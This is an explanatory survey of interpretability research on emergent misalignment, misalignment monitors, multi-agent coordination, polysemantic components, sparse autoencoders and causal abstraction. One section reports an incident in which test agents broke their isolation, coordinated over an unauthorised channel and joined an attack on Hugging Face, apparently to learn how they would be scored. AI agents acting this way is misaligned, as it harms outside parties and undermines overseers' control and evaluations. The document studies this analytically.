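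Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features produced up to 62% misaligned answers in normal models and returned misaligned models to nearly normal behaviour. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Steering shows that a feature can cause the behaviour, but not that fine-tuning works through that feature alone, since strong enough steering along several different directions has much the same result.

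Among the models that Wang's group examined, the rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. The feature also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. The score first rose above zero at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature is therefore more sensitive than the behavioural test, but the comparison is between finished models trained on different mixtures. A developer who took the rise as a forecast that the 5% models would go on to misbehave on the test would have been wrong.

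### One direction or a list of behaviours

If a single direction controlled misalignment, one number would describe a model's state. With $s$ for the model's position along that direction, the rate $r_j$ of every kind of misbehaviour $j$ would follow from it:

$$r_j = g_j(s)$$

This description would be much simpler than a list of behaviours, and it makes the testable prediction that two versions of a model with the same $s$ will misbehave in the same ways and equally often.

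In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They defined directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, and measured how far fine-tuning moved the activations along each. One combination of the seven, mainly less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking, accounted for 78.6% of the variation between runs. This combination hardly changed when they left out any one of the datasets.

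But two fine-tuned versions of a Llama model gave 4.0% and 29.2% misaligned answers, although they had moved about equally far along this axis. In two of the four models, harmless training on school mathematics moved the activations in the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. The axis therefore partly measures how much fine-tuning has changed a model.

A monitor that combined all seven traits did much better. Nghiem and colleagues fitted it to four datasets and tested it on 468 checkpoints from three others. It missed about 4 of the 217 checkpoints with more than 6% misaligned answers and raised about 5 false alarms on the other 251. The checkpoints come from only 36 training runs, so they are far from independent, and the group expects to have to recalibrate the monitor for new kinds of training.

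Models differ in how they misbehave as well as in how much. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts without making more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce errors. No fine-tuned model in Wang's study misbehaved in a pattern that matched any single feature. Schreiber and Goldstein found that only 5 of 15 affected runs got worse on both their alignment test and a truthfulness test. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could partly explain this variation, because a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning predicted its alignment score on that question afterwards.

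One direction is thus a useful summary for checking whether fine-tuning has gone wrong or for suppressing the resulting behaviour, but it is too coarse to predict what a particular model will do. A handful of directions currently seems the best compromise.

### When a group needs a description of its own

The same question arises when many models interact. If each agent (a model that takes actions over many steps) behaves as it would alone, a description of one agent and the number of agents are enough to describe the group. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a guessing game to test whether groups need more description than this. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each name a number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. They cannot communicate, don't know the size of the group, and learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. Agents that all behave identically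 do badly. For example, if the target is 100 and all ten guess 8, the sum is 80, which is too low, and if all then raise their guesses by 4, it is 120, which is too high. A group does better if some agents adjust their guesses while others keep theirs the same.

Riedl's measures rest on mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The information that two agents $X_1$ and $X_2$ give about an outcome $Y$ has four parts:

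$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{redundant} + \text{unique}_1 + \text{unique}_2 + \text{synergistic}$$

Two copies of the same bit are fully redundant. If $Y$ is 1 exactly when two random bits differ, neither bit alone says anything about $Y$ and together they determine it, so the information is all synergistic. One of Riedl's tests estimates the synergy between pairs of agents. Another compares the whole group with its members:

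$$S = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

where $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$ and $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess, adjusted for the target. A positive $S$ means that the group's error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions add up to. Ten identical agents would get a strongly negative score, because each predicts the next error as well as the whole group does and the formula subtracts that amount ten times.

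A positive score still doesn't prove interaction. Suppose ten agents ignore each other and each stays close to its own last guess, with a correlation of 0.9 between rounds. For normally distributed guesses, $S$ is about +0.6 bits, because the sum is steady but each agent's guess gives little information about it. The evidence for interaction therefore depends on the controls. Riedl shuffled the data either to break the agents' identities or to shift their guesses in time, which preserves each agent's habits but removes its alignment with the others. Further checks removed time trends and used a baseline without synergy between agents.

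Riedl ran 200 games in each of three conditions: plain instructions, a different invented personality for each agent, and personalities plus an instruction to think about what the others might do. Both tests gave evidence of synergy in every condition. But only about 3.5% of individual games had a p-value below 0.05 on the group test, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, so the evidence comes from pooling the games. The test could not reliably show whether a particular group was coordinating.

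The groups told to think about the others had the most distinct roles, and they were the only groups in which the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error. But three agents' guesses predicted it no better than those of the best pair among them. The success rate did not differ significantly between conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but the combination did (p = 0.014). Riedl takes this to mean that a group needs both a shared aim and complementary roles. These results all come from one game, chosen because it rewards complementary behaviour.

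*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes that any system's behaviour be called emergent only if there is synergy, meaning information about the outcome that the system's parts provide only in combination. This usefully excludes identical agents, which can supply only redundant information. But researchers disagree about how to calculate the components of the decomposition, and the full calculation is infeasible for even six agents.

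### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on computer security tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

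The messages are direct evidence of interaction, which Riedl had to infer from agents' guesses. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work traceable to it. Some agents risked their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. METR judges that the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone. A description of one typical agent would omit the coordinator's role and the agents' effects on one another.

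One uncontrolled incident can show that such coordination is possible, but not how likely it is or what caused it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and forecasts of rare behaviours suggest that even a very rare tendency to contact others is likely to appear somewhere among so many. METR did not examine earlier incidents during training, so its report does not establish whether training had rewarded such behaviour. The investigators also had incomplete data and relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of it.

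The number of attackers also doesn't show that the agents influenced each other. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 58% chance of joining, about 700 would have joined, give or take 17. If agents had influenced each other, the number might vary much more between incidents, perhaps from 50 to 1,100, but there was only one incident. The growth in numbers over several days is also ambiguous, because OpenAI launched new batches of agents during that time. Agents with similar training and the same impossible task could have arrived at similar plans separately.

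An experiment could separate these explanations by repeating the tests against simulated targets with three sets of groups. Agents in the first set could message each other, agents in the second could not, and agents in the third would receive messages from a different run, which would keep the encouragement to cheat but remove the exchange between agents. If the isolated agents attacked as often and got as far as the communicating ones, acting alike would be enough to explain the result. If only the groups with live messages attacked that often and got that far, and removing the coordinator set them back more than removing another agent, the group's organisation would have to be part of the explanation.

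## Interventions on the same component in different contexts

Researchers usually label a component, for example as an "induction head", after studying it on one kind of input, so the label may not describe what the component does on other inputs. Similarly, an agent that coordinates one group might be an ordinary worker in another, so "coordinator" describes its place in a group as much as the agent itself. If each component does the same thing on every input, a list of labelled components describes the network. Otherwise, the description also has to state how each component's function depends on the input.

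### Three features in two dimensions

A component is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things or does several unrelated jobs. One cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features: French text, numbers and insults. It can place their directions 120° apart:

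$$f_1=(1,\,0),\qquad f_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad f_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

If the features are present with strengths $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, the activations of the two neurons are

$$n_1 = s_1 - \tfrac12(s_2+s_3),\qquad n_2 = \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}(s_2-s_3)$$

A later layer can read a feature by measuring how far the activations point in its direction. For French text alone, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, so ignoring negative values leaves only the French feature. For French text with numbers, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, which leaves the two correct features at half strength. If all three features are equally strong, they cancel out and the activations carry no information about them. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

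Neither neuron represents a single feature. The second is positive for numbers, negative for insults and unaffected by French. It would look like a number detector on a dataset without insults and an insult detector on one without numbers, although the network is the same.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues examined single neurons in BERT's final layer, and many seemed to encode one simple concept. When they repeated the experiment on the same model with a different dataset, the apparent meanings no longer held. They recommend distinguishing directions that have a meaning within one dataset from those that have the same meaning in every dataset.

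Some neurons may have the same effect in every context. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) examines neurons that promote one particular next token, and argues that they should do so regardless of context. The prompts for each neuron came from at least two kinds of text, which somewhat reduces the risk of mistaking its role in one kind of text for its role in all text. But the researchers studied these neurons only near their highest activations, and a neuron can represent something else at lower activations.

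Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) studied that possibility in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. They first selected the 30% of GPT-2's neurons with the highest activations on positive film reviews, and the 30% with the highest activations on negative ones. The two sets overlapped by more than 60%, which is only about twice the 30% expected by chance. A neuron that is highly active on nearly all text would also fall into both sets without encoding either sentiment.

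Their second finding is more informative. For a given neuron, the activations for each concept formed roughly a bell curve, and in the most active neurons the curves for different concepts often overlapped little. They therefore assigned each concept a range around its mean $\mu$, in units of its standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$[\mu-\tau\sigma,\;\mu+\tau\sigma]$$

where $\tau$ sets the width. Suppressing a neuron only when its activation fell in the range for one concept did less damage to other concepts than suppressing it altogether, by up to 25 percentage points. A label for a neuron may thus need to include the size of its activation. This works less well in early layers, where the curves overlap heavily.

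### Heads with several jobs

Attention heads can be polysemantic too. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes heads that promote the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". It found that one of these heads also helps prediction on ordinary text by copying earlier tokens, promoting numbers larger than an earlier one, and completing acronyms, such as "AP" after "one or more access points (". Promoting a larger number could be a loose form of counting upwards, but completing an acronym is hard to describe that way.

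*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) surveyed all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. For each head, the researchers inspected the ten features it contributed to most. They found only 14 heads whose ten features were all closely related, and concluded that about 90% of the heads do at least two tasks. To check one head without relying on these features, they built a dataset for each of two tasks it seemed to do, then ablated each head in its layer in turn. Removing that head raised the loss most on both datasets.

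The 90% figure depends on what counts as "closely related", and the survey acknowledges that it may have missed patterns at some levels of abstraction. For example, a head that copies names in one text and dates in another has two tasks if tasks are sorted by subject matter, but only one if they are sorted by operation. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* points out that several heads may also share one computation, which becomes recognisable only once their outputs are added in the residual stream. A head that looks polysemantic by itself could be part of such a group.

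### Circuits that serve several tasks

If a head performs one general operation, it should appear in the circuits for different tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick tested this in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) by comparing the indirect-object task (choosing "Mary" over "John") with a task of naming the colour of one object from a list. In GPT-2 Medium, the two circuits shared about 78% of their heads. This overlap makes sense because both tasks require the model to pick one item from the context and suppress the alternatives.

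However, a shared head may not receive the same information or have the same effect in both tasks. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes work by Nainani and colleagues (2024), who varied the prompts of the indirect-object task. The model reused the same heads but with additional connections between them. Tasks can also share heads merely because their answers have the same format. *Causal Localization* acknowledges this possibility in its own comparison, where both tasks had yes-or-no answers, and concludes that one should assume neither reuse nor its absence in a new setting.

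Some attention heads in translation models may also perform general operations. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports that strengthening a few heads' attention between related tokens improved translation across several grammatical phenomena and language pairs. The researchers suggest that these heads add a common component to the residual stream each time, but they did not isolate it.

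### When other components make up for a missing one

Ablation can give a misleading picture of a component's role because the rest of the network responds to the change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model during factual recall, a later attention layer compensated for part of the effect. This surprised them because the model had been trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so teaches a network to cope with missing parts. They also found that late layers of neurons limit the model's confidence by pushing down its most likely token.

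Invented numbers show how large the distortion can be. A logit is a raw output score for a token, and the margin is the right answer's logit minus that of a wrong one:

| Contribution to the margin | Intact network | Main head ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Main head | +2.0 | 0 |
| Backup head | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| Late layer that limits confidence | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The ablation lowers the margin by 0.5, only a quarter of what the main head contributed directly. Kadem and Zheng (2026) explain in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that redundancy causes a similar problem. In Singh's networks, for example, the other induction heads could compensate for the loss of the strongest one. Importance measured by ablation therefore depends partly on what else is in the network.

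*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes that the backup head changes its function when the main head is removed. It argues that the components that seem to react were already opposing the main head in the intact model, in proportion to its output. Suppose a counterweight always contributes −0.35 times what the main head does. When the main head adds 2.0 to the margin, the counterweight subtracts 0.7. Ablating the main head removes both contributions, so the margin falls by 1.3 instead of 2.0, even though the counterweight follows the same rule throughout. On the indirect-object task, all seven heads that followed the paper's proposed rule were counterweights. This shows that a component's effect can change while its function stays the same, but not that every case of compensation works this way.

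### The same facts under different instructions

To compare a head's effects across tasks, an experimenter should keep the rest of the input the same. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, did this with small graphs. Each prompt states whether each of three arrows between invented names, A→B, B→C and A→C, is present. Only the instruction differs between tasks. "Compose path" asks whether A→B and B→C are both present, and "read direct edge" asks only about A→C. If the first two arrows are present and the third is absent, the right answer is "yes" for "compose path" and "no" for "read direct edge".

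They used five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters: Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Falcon-H1. In each, they selected three attention heads at increasing depth (H1, H2 and H3) and one later point in the residual stream. They took two kinds of measurement.

Influence is the effect of one site on a later one. The researchers pushed a head's output two standard deviations up and two down along a fixed direction, one that separates the two instructions, and recorded the later site's position $z$ along its own such direction:

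$$I = \frac{z^{+}-z^{-}}{4}$$

An influence of 0.01 means that a push of one standard deviation moves the later site by 0.01 standard deviations. A site's importance is how much replacing its output with its average lowers the right answer's margin.

In the smaller Falcon model, H1's influence changed with the instruction as follows:

| Influence of H1 on | Compose path | Read direct edge | Average |
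|---|---|---|---|
| H2 | −0.0145 | 0.00101 | −0.0067 |
| H3 | 0.0107 | 0.0238 | 0.0173 |
| Later residual stream | 0.0446 | 0.0346 | 0.0396 |

The average influence of H1 on H2, about −0.0067, is a poor summary of either task. It is less than half the strength of the influence when the model composes a path, and it has the wrong sign for reading a direct edge. The direct-edge value is positive, but so small that it is safer to say the influence nearly disappears than that it reverses. For H1's influence on the later residual stream, the average is within 15% of the values for both tasks and would do as a rough summary. A single number that ignores context can therefore be adequate for one of a head's connections and useless for another.

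In the other four models, the largest changes also involved H2. To compare whole patterns, Mohapatra and Bassett treated each model's six influence values as a vector and measured the angle between the vectors for the two tasks. They did the same with the four importance values. The angle was larger for influence than for importance in every model, by 30° in Gemma, 14° in Llama, 12° in Qwen and 0.8° in the larger Falcon.

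This comparison shows that influence depends on the task, but not that it depends on the task more than importance does. The residual stream accounts for at least 97.8% of the squared length of the importance vector, so changes in the heads can barely turn that vector. When Mohapatra and Bassett left the residual stream out of both vectors, the influence vector turned less than the importance vector in Gemma and Falcon and more in Qwen and Llama, and none of the differences was statistically clear. The angle also doesn't reflect changes in a vector's length. In Gemma, the importance of the residual stream fell from 8.0 to 3.3 logits between the tasks, while the importance vector turned by only 4°.

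### Changing the task from inside

Mohapatra and Bassett then switched the task without changing the prompt. The new instructions were "read fact 1" (A→B) and "read fact 2" (B→C). They averaged the activations of Gemma and Qwen under each instruction and took the difference:

$$\Delta = \bar h_{\text{read fact 2}} - \bar h_{\text{read fact 1}}$$

They added $\Delta$ to the activations before layer 12 while the written instruction still specified fact 1, and subtracted it when the instruction specified fact 2. On all 512 prompts where the two facts differed, each model gave the answer to the other question. On the 512 prompts where the facts agreed, each model's answers stayed correct. Random changes of the same size altered no answers.

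The heads followed the switch. To see which fact a head responds to, the researchers changed one fact at a time and measured the squared change in the head's output. For H3 in Gemma, with the instruction "read fact 1", this gave:

| Fact changed | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 | 16.4 | 0.14 |
| Fact 2 | 0.21 | 16.7 |
| Fact 3 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The pattern of influence among the sites also moved towards the one normally found under the other instruction, and the squared distance between the two fell by 93% in Gemma and 77% in Qwen. But resetting H2 or H3 alone to its output before the edit undid at most 1.6% of the change in the answer, so these heads take part in the switch but don't control it. Most other heads in the later layers changed in the same way, and compensation could also hide some of a single head's effect.

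The last step was to test whether knowing the task helps to predict one head's effect on another. The researchers pushed H2 along two directions and recorded the changes at H2, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and at H3, $b_1$ and $b_2$. These give a linear map from one to the other:

$$M = \frac12\sum_{k=1}^{2}\frac{b_k a_k^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert a_k\rVert^2}$$

For each prompt, Mohapatra and Bassett had one map without the edit and one with it. They then gave H2 the output it would have had if one fact had been different, and predicted H3's response using either the map for the current state or the average of the two maps. The map for the current state gave a mean squared error 53.6% lower than the average did in Gemma, but only 5.0% lower in Qwen.

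| Mean squared error | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting no response | 0.0408 | 0.1240 |
| Average of the two maps | 0.0161 | 0.1052 |
| Map for the current state | 0.0075 | 0.1000 |

Comparing the maps with a prediction of no response shows why the two models differ so much. In Gemma, the map for the current state removes 82% of that prediction's error, and the average map removes 60%. In Qwen, they remove 19% and 15%. A linear map from H2 to H3 misses most of the response in Qwen even when it is matched to the task, so the 5.0% is poor evidence that context matters little there. The relation may be nonlinear, or the two directions may not cover the changes that matter. In both models, the researchers had to make new measurements on each prompt before predicting its response. The results show that the current state matters, but they don't yet provide a compact description that someone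 could apply to a new prompt.

### A head's average and its departures from it

Some averages are more informative than Falcon's −0.0067. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) measured how well an attention head's average behaviour describes the head. In physics, a mean-field approximation replaces many individual interactions with their average. The paper's version averages the attention that a head gives from one vocabulary item to another across a large body of text.

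Suppose that a head, when processing "was", gives an average attention of 0.1 to "October" and 0.3 to "the" in texts that contain them. For a text with only these two earlier words, the mean field rescales the numbers so that they add up to 1, and predicts weights of 25% and 75%. It then predicts the head's output from these weights $\hat A_t$ and the average vector $\mu_t$ that the head reads from each word $t$:

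$$\hat z = \sum_t \hat A_t\,\mu_t$$

The deviation is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the actual output $z$ and this prediction. With $A_t$ for the actual attention and $v_t$ for the vector actually read, the difference between the outputs splits into two sums:

$$z-\hat z = \sum_t (A_t-\hat A_t)\,v_t \;+\; \sum_t \hat A_t\,(v_t-\mu_t)$$

The first sum is large if the head attends to "October" far more than usual. The second is large if the head attends to "October" as usual but the word carries unusual content, for instance because earlier layers have linked it to the Russian Revolution.

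The mean field predicted averages over many texts well. Adler and colleagues used it to predict the average vector for each of the 1,000 most common tokens, layer by layer, without running the model on any further text. Over all layers, the cosine between the predicted and true averages was 0.91 in GPT-2 and about 0.82 in Qwen3-14B. The mean field was also enough early in training, when replacing all the heads' outputs with its predictions for these tokens left the loss of three Pythia models practically unchanged up to about step 100. The gap in loss began to widen shortly afterwards and grew quickly as induction heads formed.

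In a fully trained GPT-2, the cost of the same replacement depended on the prompt:

| Prompt | Average deviation | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, partly repeated | 0.46 | +9.2 |
| Solved examples of a task | 0.37 | +9.9 |
| Ordinary web text | 0.29 | +2.4 |
| Random tokens, no repetition | 0.29 | −0.8 |

Models lose the most performance where they need the context to find the answer. But a head's deviation from its average doesn't alone show that the head is making good use of the context, because the deviation was as high on random tokens as on ordinary text. Unfamiliar combinations of words can also make a head deviate.

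### When a label without a context is enough

Adler and colleagues ranked GPT-2's heads by how far their typical outputs depart from the mean field. Induction heads and name movers, which copy a name from the context to the answer, came near the top. Previous-token heads and duplicate-token heads, which detect repetitions, came near the bottom, with deviations close to zero. The researchers suggest that early heads mark every position by a uniform rule and later heads use these marks to look something up.

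The ranking can't serve as a list of heads that deserve a fixed label. For a previous-token head, the mean field is wrong about nearly every text, because the head attends to one token while the average spreads attention over many. The errors cancel because Adler and colleagues averaged the head's output over texts before comparing it with the prediction. "Attends to the previous token" better describes what the head does in a given text and requires no knowledge of the task.

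In many contexts, an induction head follows the same rule of finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. Its deviation is large because the result depends on the text. A large deviation therefore means that the average can't describe the head, but a fixed label still might.

How detailed a description must be depends on the question. A mean field with a small deviation is enough to describe a head's average output on a common word. To describe its output in a particular text, the description must state a rule that takes the context as input and holds on texts not used to find it. Predicting how removing or changing the head will affect the answer also requires knowing that later components respond to its output in much the same way each time. Falcon's H1 does not meet this last requirement in its connection to H2, whatever rule H1 itself follows.

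### One function with different inputs

Mohapatra and Bassett's measurements are compatible with each head having a single function. In a strict sense this must be true, since the weights are the same under both instructions and every head computes the same mathematical function of its inputs. A simple fixed rule can also produce effects that change with context. Suppose one head outputs $x = 1$ if B→C is present and 0 otherwise, and a later component multiplies $x$ by $c$, which is 1 if A→C is present and 0 otherwise. The influence of $x$ on the result is then 1 in one context and 0 in the other, and the average of ½ describes neither. In both contexts, $x$ still indicates whether B→C is present, and the later component still multiplies it by $c$.

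The task edit fits this reading well. H3 in Gemma responds to fact 1 before the edit and to fact 2 after it, with almost the same strength, so one label, such as "passes on the requested fact", covers both cases. The label "reads fact 1" would be too narrow, but that would be a mistake in the description, not evidence that the head lacks a function.

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes attention heads by their weights instead of by the tasks they perform. It treats a head as a channel that transmits information between two words if both match certain directions in the head's weight matrices. These directions are the same for every prompt, so this description doesn't need an ever-growing list of task names. The directions show which inputs a head can respond to, but not what later components will do with its output.

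Mohapatra and Bassett tested this last point in versions of Gemma and Qwen that they had fine-tuned on graph tasks. The models had to determine whether B→C and A→C were both present. The researchers targeted one arrow by adding the same change to H2's output in two contexts. The answer depended on the targeted arrow when the other arrow was present, but not when it was absent. H3's squared response was 1.40 times as large in the first context as in the second in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen, so its typical size was about 18% and 24% larger.

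The change at H2 was identical, so different inputs to H2 can't explain the difference. H2's effect depends on the state of the network that receives its output. But H3 may still follow one fixed rule that combines H2's output with information about the other arrow, like the multiplication above. In Gemma, the effect appeared for only one of the two arrows and slightly reversed for the other after comparison with random changes.

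A fuller experiment would test the rule and the receiving network separately:

1. Propose a rule for H3, such as "the output shows whether the requested fact is present". Estimate its constants from two instructions and then freeze them.
2. Use the rule to predict H3's output on new graphs and under new instructions, such as "read fact 3", without measuring anything again on those prompts.
3. Run the same graph under two instructions. Insert H3's output from one run into the other, and check whether the same output has the same effect on later layers in both.
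4. Where the effects differ, transfer the other inputs of the receiving component as well, one at a time, to find which of them accounts for the difference.

If the frozen rule predicts H3's output and that output has the same effect in both runs, H3 has one function and the tasks only give it different inputs. If the rule holds but the effects differ, H3 can keep its label, but the description has to include the components that read from it. H3 would need a separate label for each context only if no reasonably short rule predicts its output under the new instructions. Mohapatra and Bassett have not yet tried the second step, and they call prediction beyond the measured prompts a central open question.

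## Descriptions of one network at several granularities

Researchers can describe the same attention head narrowly, as "reads fact 1", or more broadly, as "passes on the requested fact". Similarly, they can divide a network's activations into a few broad features or many narrow ones. The choice would matter little if every careful analysis found the same parts. Some researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would find such parts.

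### How a sparse autoencoder works

The entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are called latents, and each has a direction in the model's activations. Given an activation vector $x$, an encoder computes how active each latent is, and a decoder adds up the directions of the active ones to rebuild $x$:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

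The function $\sigma$ turns negative values into zero, so most latents are inactive on any given token. Training adjusts both sets of weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many latents, often by summing their activations, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers hope that each latent will represent one feature, even where the network holds several in superposition.

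The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger dictionary it split into three: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. This is called feature splitting. If splitting were the only change as dictionaries grew, a large dictionary would be a finer version of a small one, and a researcher could move between them much as between "fruit" and "apples and pears".

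### Small dictionaries omit features and large ones combine them

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether any dictionary is both complete and made of indivisible parts. They trained eight sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 small:

| Latents in dictionary | Active per token | Reconstruction error | Performance kept |
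|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

The last column shows how much of the model's predictive performance remains when the reconstruction replaces the real activations, compared with replacing them with zeros. The error keeps falling as the dictionary gets larger.

To find out what the extra latents do, the group moved them from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. A latent that lowers the smaller dictionary's error adds missing information, while one that raises the error duplicates information already there. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classed a latent as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary.

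By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were novel. Chance differences between training runs can't explain so many, because 94% of latents had a close match between two dictionaries of the same size. Adding the novel latents to the smallest dictionary cut its error by almost 10%, roughly half of the difference between the two dictionaries' errors. One novel latent responds to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59 and the larger one's by 0.29. Novelty is still a matter of degree. Leask and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.7 after looking at the data, and needed 0.4 for two dictionaries trained on a Gemma model.

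The penalty causes a different problem in large dictionaries. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have one latent for every combination. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and each is present with strength 1, the two separate latents incur a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single "blue square" latent gives the same reconstruction with an activation of $\sqrt2$ and a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours combined latents, even though they add no information.

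The group looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary instead of on the model's activations. This meta-dictionary had 2,304 entries and used about four of them for each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts including science, famous people, Germany and words that begin with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary small dictionary.

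This is good evidence that many latents in a large dictionary are not indivisible. But the meta-dictionary accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the listed parts do not fully account for "Einstein". The split also does not show that GPT-2 computes with the parts, since the network might look up Einstein as a unit even if a statistical procedure can split the direction.

Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. Their tests support this. When they used a single latent to detect a property of a text, such as its language or whether a review was positive, the best size varied between datasets. When they removed a concept by switching off latents, larger dictionaries tended to do worse. They offer no rule for choosing a size in advance, and they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.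 Their results also suggest that another dictionary might have divided the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o or merged it with something else.

### Testing an algorithm by exchanging values

A dictionary lists a network's parts but not how the network uses them. Causal abstraction is a way to test a complete explanation, written as an algorithm with named intermediate steps. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes causal abstraction as a relation between causal models of different granularity. The algorithm is a coarse-graining of the network if changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as the corresponding change in the network.

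Two-digit addition gives a simple example. A possible algorithm adds the units, records whether there is a carry, and then adds the tens and the carry. To test whether a network has a "carry" variable, an experimenter does the following:

1. Choose a base problem, 27 + 64 = 91, which has a carry, and a source problem, 18 + 11 = 29, which has none.
2. In the algorithm, replace the base's carry with the source's. The units digit is still 1, but the tens now add up to 8, so the answer becomes 81.
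3. In the network, copy the activations thought to hold the carry from the source run into the base run, and see whether the network also answers 81.

This is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a definite prediction. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of problem pairs on which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. It depends on the choice of pairs. If half of them have the same carry in both problems, an intervention that does nothing will score 50%.

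The carry may not sit in any single neuron, so researchers usually apply an alignment map $\phi$ to the activations first. With $h_b$ and $h_s$ for the activations in the base and source runs, the edited activations are

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_b)\ \text{with the chosen coordinates taken from}\ \phi(h_s)\big)$$

In the standard method, distributed alignment search, $\phi$ is a rotation, trained to make the network agree with the algorithm as often as possible. The researcher has to specify the algorithm, because the search only finds the best place for it in the network.

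### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation can pass such tests. They used a network small enough that they could check nearly every candidate explanation. It had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler logic gates, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". These two give the same outputs but have different intermediate values. For example, when both inputs are 1, "A or B" and "A and B" are both true, while "A without B" and "B without A" are both false.

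The group first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all. One neuron can have several readings. For example, if its activation is the sum of the two inputs, it takes the values 0, 1 and 2. The neuron computes "A or B" if values above 0.5 count as "true", and "A and B" if only values above 1.5 do.

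Méloux and colleagues started with only two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that matched their steps. Both algorithms fitted, and 159 mappings had perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, so the search did not single out one explanation.

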